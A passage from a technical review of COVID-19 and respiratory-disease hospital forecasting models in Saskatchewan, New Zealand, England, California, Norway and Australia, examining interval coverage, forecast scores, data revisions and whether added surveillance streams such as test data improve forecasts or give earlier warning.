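A 14-day window is also short for judging a measure's effect on hospitals. In the Saskatchewan model, infected people who need hospital care reach it after 11.6 days on average (2.9 + 2.7 + 6.0). A 14-day run could therefore show little effect on beds even if the measure would greatly reduce admissions in the third and fourth weeks.

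Vaccination works even more slowly. At the assumed efficacy of 80%, raising the daily pace from 0.5% to 0.75% of the population would protect an extra 2.8% of people by the end of the window, or about half that averaged over the window. In the text, this experiment is a 50% higher vaccination rate, but in a figure caption it is greater protection among 50% of the population, which would have a much larger effect.

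### Wide intervals and revised data in New Zealand

Unlike the Saskatoon forecasts, New Zealand's forecasts for the 2025 winter come with a coverage table. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* describes a particle filter that forecast national COVID-19 cases and admissions, as well as influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) admissions at four Auckland hospitals. The team checked each of 20 weekly forecasts, with origins from 4 May to 14 September, against the daily counts for the following 28 days.

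| Stream | Inside 50% intervals | Inside 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 60.9% | 99.5% |
| COVID-19 admissions | 61.1% | 97.7% |
| Influenza admissions | 62.7% | 99.6% |
| RSV admissions | 68.5% | 98.2% |

All eight figures are above the stated level, and the team concluded that the model overstated its uncertainty. But part of the excess arises because the counts are small whole numbers. With a Poisson mean of 2, a 50% interval from a perfect forecast contains 72% of counts. RSV counts were often zero, so their 68.5% coverage may be close to what a perfect forecast would achieve. COVID-19 cases peaked at about 28 a day, so rounding explains less of their excess.

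The intervals were wide partly because small differences in R compound over 28 days. The model's prior keeps R between about 0.82 and 1.22 most of the time. If R stayed at 1.22 for all 28 days, COVID-19 infections would increase more than fivefold.

The 20 forecasts overlap and cover only 23 weeks, fewer than six separate 28-day periods. They all come from one winter with fairly gradual peaks. Health officials did not receive all 20 at the time, because the first reports contained no forecasts while the team was still testing the model.

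The forecasts sometimes got the trend wrong despite their high coverage. Early in the season, the model was slow to detect the rise in COVID-19 and its forecasts were too low, although most counts still fell inside the 95% intervals. Around the influenza peak, the 29 June forecast was very wide and somewhat too high, but the following week's forecast was better.

The team scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score on a log scale. The average score was 0.25 for COVID-19 cases and 0.39 for COVID-19 admissions. A single-number forecast that was off by a factor of about 1.3 for cases and about 1.5 for admissions would get the same scores. The team didn't compare the scores with those of a simple baseline, so we can't tell from them how much the model improved on one.

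Data revisions caused some of the errors. The latest week of COVID-19 case counts was regularly too low until health officials revised it upwards a week later, so the current trend also looked too low. The effect was largest in late July. The team refitted a separate trend model to the final data up to the same dates and confirmed that the downward bias largely came from the missing cases.

COVID-19 admissions were harder to correct. Hospitals added some late, and officials later reclassified others as unrelated to COVID-19, so the count for one day could change several times in either direction. For most reports, the real-time estimates were higher than the final ones. Influenza and RSV admissions changed at most once, and their estimated trends agreed better with the final trends. The team could not model the revisions in advance because it had no earlier versions of the data. It now has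 15 weekly versions from 2025 to learn from.

### Forecasts made just before a change

In England, the EpiBeds model's forecast intervals were too narrow. EpiBeds combines a model of infection in the community with compartments for hospital patients. Overton and colleagues fitted it by Markov chain Monte Carlo to daily admissions, occupied hospital beds, occupied intensive-care beds and hospital deaths. They tested two-week forecasts from the 1st and 15th of each month, starting on 1 April 2020.

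| Stream | Inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Admissions | 76% |
| Hospital beds | 80% |
| Intensive-care beds | 73% |
| Deaths | 80% |
| All four streams | 77% |

Overton and colleagues call this "reasonably good model performance", but 23% of the observations fell outside intervals that should have contained 90% of them. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals were only about three quarters as wide as they should have been. If each of the roughly 18 forecasts counts as one observation, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the excess of 13 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its size is uncertain.

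The forecast errors clustered in time. For the forecast from 15 April 2020, made after admissions had peaked, the model could not fit all four streams at once and predicted numbers that were too high. In September and October, infection spread from younger to older people. Older patients were less likely to enter intensive care and more likely to die, so the forecasts were too high for intensive-care beds and too low for deaths.

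The forecast from 1 December missed the trend completely. England's second lockdown ended the next day, and the more transmissible Alpha variant was spreading. With later data, Overton and colleagues estimated that R had already risen from 0.80 to 1.15 around 18 November. In their model, an infected person takes about ten days on average to reach hospital, so by 1 December the hospital data had barely begun to reflect the rise.

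The model also could not represent uncertainty about future transmission, because it changed the transmission rate only on chosen dates and held it constant during the forecast. When the team knew that a policy was about to change, it often sent the health service several scenarios with different values of R. This was sensible, but the scenarios had no probabilities attached, so their coverage could not be checked.

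Kaiser Permanente's forecasts failed at similar moments. Finch and colleagues fitted their model to hospital admissions every week from 31 March to 22 December 2020. The first two forecasts relied on data from before strict social distancing, and their medians were 2.61 and 1.86 times the actual number of admissions. Later errors were largest at the start of each new wave:

| Forecast from | Average error | Average error a week later |
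|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 48.8% | 23.0% |
| 27 October | 47.1% | 14.5% |

The model therefore recovered quickly once admissions had started to rise, although Finch and colleagues warn that it could take up to three weeks to reflect a change in transmission. They suggest that users add a change in the contact rate by hand when they know of an event such as schools reopening.

After the first two forecasts, actual admissions fell outside the 99% interval in two of the remaining 37 weeks. One was the week of 27 October. The paper gives the other as 6 June, which is probably a misprint for 30 June, since the forecasts began on Tuesdays and 6 June was a Saturday. If the forecasts were independent and the intervals correct, two or more misses in 37 weeks would happen about 5% of the time.

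Results for daily admissions looked much better. Finch and colleagues tested whether the daily counts fell evenly across their forecast distributions, as in a probability integral transform, and obtained a p-value of 0.97, which is consistent with good calibration on average. But daily noise can hide a wrong trend. If a model predicts 17 admissions a day and the true average is 20, the gap under Poisson noise is only 0.7 standard deviations for a single day but 1.9 for a weekly total. Hospital managers had more reason to care about the errors of almost 50% as new waves began.

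The model also estimated that 9.1% of members (95% credible interval 8.7% to 9.4%) had been infected by 15 September, counting hidden infections. An antibody survey that month, weighted by where members lived, suggested 7.5%. Finch and colleagues consider the two figures broadly consistent, partly because antibodies fade and the survey may have missed some past infections. The 95% interval still looks too narrow, since the model estimated the size of the epidemic from admissions alone.

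### Good calibration for admissions but not for cases

Engebretsen and colleagues call the three-week forecasts of Norway's regional model "precise and well-calibrated". They tested the model by forecasting weekly hospital admissions and confirmed cases in the country's 11 counties from five dates: 1 September, 1 October and 1 November 2020, and 1 March and 1 April 2021.

The 50% and 95% intervals had good coverage for admissions but low coverage for cases. This is probably because the team had fitted the model to a seven-day average of cases, which smooths out daily variation. The term "well-calibrated" therefore applies only to the admissions forecasts, the ones Norwegian hospitals used.

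Even for admissions, the evidence is limited. Eleven counties, three weeks and five dates give 165 observations. The standard error of 95% coverage would be 1.7 percentage points if these were independent, but almost 10 points if the results within each forecast were perfectly correlated, because there would then be only five independent observations. Many counties also had few admissions, which tends to raise coverage.

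The team compared the regional model with two others. One used the same R for the whole country, and the other assumed that each county's last two weeks of data would repeat without a trend. To score all counties together, the team used the energy score, which extends the continuous ranked probability score to several quantities at once:

$$ES(F,\mathbf y) = E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf y\rVert - \tfrac12 E\lVert \mathbf X-\mathbf X'\rVert$$

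Here $\mathbf y$ is the list of observed county counts, $\mathbf X$ and $\mathbf X'$ are independent draws from the joint forecast, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. Large counties have the most influence because the score uses raw counts.

The regional model's county forecasts were clearly better than the national model's, and also better than the simple regional model's. For Norway as a whole, the national model was slightly better one week ahead, and the regional model was better at two and three weeks. The county result is good evidence that separate county values of R helped local forecasts, because both models were tested on the same dates and data. It is weaker evidence of how large the advantage would be in another year, because there were only five dates.

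Engebretsen and colleagues also ran the test on data with no recent cases missing, whereas in routine work they had to estimate how many cases from the last four days laboratories had yet to report. They assumed in their forecasts that transmission would not change. The forecast from 1 April 2021 was too high for the country and for the populous county of Viken, because new restrictions in late March had not yet affected the data.

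The model forecast admissions well, but its estimate of hidden infections was incorrect. It estimated that testing found about 55% to 70% of infections, while a large antibody study suggested about 90%. If testing found 900 infections, the total would be about 1,000 based on the study and about 1,300 to 1,600 based on the model.

The published check of Norway's particle filter is smaller still, because Storvik and colleagues compared only one three-week forecast, from 1 July 2021, with later data on a graph. They judged the forecast good, and it correctly predicted that cases would rise. A single forecast can reveal a gross error, but it can't establish how often the forecast intervals contain the later data.

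### Calculating beds after fitting cases

Most of these systems used hospital data to estimate the epidemic. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* instead describes using sequential Monte Carlo to fit a model to reported cases, forecasting cases from 14 to 28 April 2020, and then calculating how many hospital beds those cases would need.

The calculation used the ages of recent cases and the chance that a case of each age would need hospital or intensive care. With the published figures, 100 cases lead to about 12 hospital admissions and 2 intensive-care admissions on average. The team assumed mean stays of 11 days on a ward and 14 in intensive care. A steady 100 cases a day would therefore eventually fill about 130 ward beds and 27 intensive-care beds.

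This arrangement is simple, and the bed counts were not used to fit the model, so they can serve as a check. But nothing in the calculation corrects the predicted beds if they are wrong. For example, a case aged 70 to 79 was almost five times as likely to need hospital care as one aged 19 to 29, so if infection moved into older age groups, the same number of cases would need many more beds. The forecast would not reflect the change until someone updated the ages.

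The team forecast that demand in Australia would stay well below capacity, which it put at more than 25,000 ward beds and 1,100 intensive-care beds. Australia confirmed only 308 cases from 14 April to 1 May, which would lead to about 37 hospital admissions at the published rates. Because the forecast was right by such a large margin, its success is a very weak test of the forecast intervals.

EpiBeds shows why bed calculations need current data on length of stay. In England, patients who survived intensive care spent an average of 15.9 days there in the first wave and 8.6 days in the second. Ten such admissions a day would eventually fill 159 beds at the first-wave average, but only 86 at the second-wave average. Patients who died in intensive care stayed longer in the second wave, 15.3 days instead of 11.8. Overton and colleagues accounted for these differences by putting patients with different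 outcomes in separate compartments.

### Does an extra stream improve a forecast?

Comparing different systems can't answer this question. Kaiser Permanente used one stream, EpiBeds four and Saskatchewan eight, but they covered different places and periods, and their teams measured errors differently. Comparing the models within New Zealand's system can't answer it either, because the diseases and the numbers of patients differed as well as the streams. The COVID-19 model used both cases and admissions, while the influenza and RSV models used admissions alone. For admissions, the COVID-19 model scored 0.39, which was better than the influenza model's 0.45 but worse than the RSV model's 0.32.

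A fair way to judge a surveillance stream is to run the same model on the same dates with and without it. Engebretsen and colleagues did this for hospital forecasts in Norway. When they fitted the model to both test data and admissions, its forecasts of admissions were systematically too low. Leaving out the test data made the central forecasts more accurate but the intervals considerably wider.

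Narrower intervals are no advantage if the extra data introduce a bias. For example, a forecast of admissions might have a standard deviation of 10 without test data. If adding the test data reduced this to 5 but made the forecast 8 admissions too low on average, the 95% intervals would contain only 64% of the counts, compared with 95% without the test data.

The Norwegian bias probably arose because the test data and the admissions were inconsistent with each other. Testing rules changed in ways that the number of tests did not capture, so the model's fit was a compromise between the two streams. This is as much a reason to model the test data better as to leave them out.

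Finch and colleagues used admissions alone because Kaiser Permanente had changed its testing policy several times, and deaths were fewer and came later. These are good reasons, but the published results include no forecasts from a version of the model that also used tests, so they don't show whether using admissions alone improved accuracy.

American studies of data vintages also suggest caution. In *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, adding cases as first reported made hospital forecasts worse overall. Part of the gain that McDonald and colleagues found from extra indicators depended on data that would not have been available at the time of the forecast.

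For the eight-stream Saskatchewan model, Li and colleagues cite other work by their group as evidence that even lower-quality data can sometimes improve predictions. Their Saskatoon forecast table covers only the full model, so it doesn't show what each stream adds. To test wastewater, for example, they would need to set its likelihood term to 1 on every day, rerun all the forecasts and compare the scores. The model already sets that term to 1 on days without a wastewater measurement, so the test would need computing time but no new method.

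Such a test can mislead when two streams contain nearly the same information, because removing either one will change little, although removing both could do great harm. An agency also can't use the marginal likelihood to choose between sets of streams. Storvik and colleagues report a log marginal likelihood of −3,009 with tests and −1,221 without them. The lower value doesn't mean that the tests made the model worse, because the model with tests also has to predict hundreds of daily test results, each of which lowers the total. A fair comparison measures how well each version predicts the same admissions.

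An extra stream can also help estimate a model's parameters, whatever its effect on forecast scores. EpiBeds needed several hospital streams to estimate how patients moved between wards, intensive care and discharge. Even four streams could not determine the death rate in intensive care, because the death counts did not distinguish patients who had been there from those who had not. For example, if 13% of patients enter intensive care, total deaths are the same whether 30% of them die and 23.4% of all patients die without entering intensive care, or the figures are 40% and 22.1%. Overton and colleagues had to use individual patient records to narrow down the rate.

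### Earlier warning and better scores

A data stream can give earlier warning of a rise in transmission even if adding it makes the average forecast score worse. In Norway, positive tests came about four days after infection and hospital admissions about 14, so a rise could appear in the tests about ten days sooner. If infections grow by 4% a day, an agency that acts ten days earlier faces about a third fewer new infections per day.

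Storvik and colleagues found some evidence of this advantage. From August 2020, when test data became available to the model, estimates of R based on admissions alone were smoother than those based on both streams, so the test data let the filter follow shorter changes. They estimated that they could detect a change in transmission after about a week. However, a less smooth estimate is not always more accurate, and nobody knows the true R. Some of the short changes could have come from changes in testing rather than in transmission.

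Earlier data might have helped EpiBeds detect the rise in R that its forecast missed. If R rose around 18 November 2020, the first affected admissions would have come around 28 November on average, three days before that forecast. With Norway's delay of four days, positive tests would have begun to reflect the rise around 22 November, six days before admissions. Occupied beds and deaths could not have given an earlier warning, because they follow admissions.

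Average scores can hide this benefit because transmission changes direction in only a few weeks of the year. Suppose a forecast has these errors with and without test data:

| | Ordinary weeks (90%) | Weeks around a turn (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions only | 10 | 40 | 13.0 |
| Admissions and tests | 12 | 25 | 13.3 |

The version with tests forecasts slightly worse on average but much better when the epidemic changes direction. It might suit a hospital that has to cancel operations at short notice better than one that orders routine supplies.

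Agencies therefore need a separate test of early warning. They could set each version of the model to give an alarm whenever at least 90% of the particles' weight has R above 1. They could then count how many days before a sustained rise in admissions each version gave its alarm, and how many alarms were not followed by a rise. They need both counts because a version that gives an alarm every week will never be late. A single system covers only a few waves a year, so a convincing result would need data from several years or many regions.

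The agency could also keep both versions, using admissions alone for the main bed forecast, as Kaiser Permanente did, and watching the version with tests for signs that the trend is turning. If their forecasts diverge, transmission or testing has probably changed, and staff can check which before the next wave of patients arrives.
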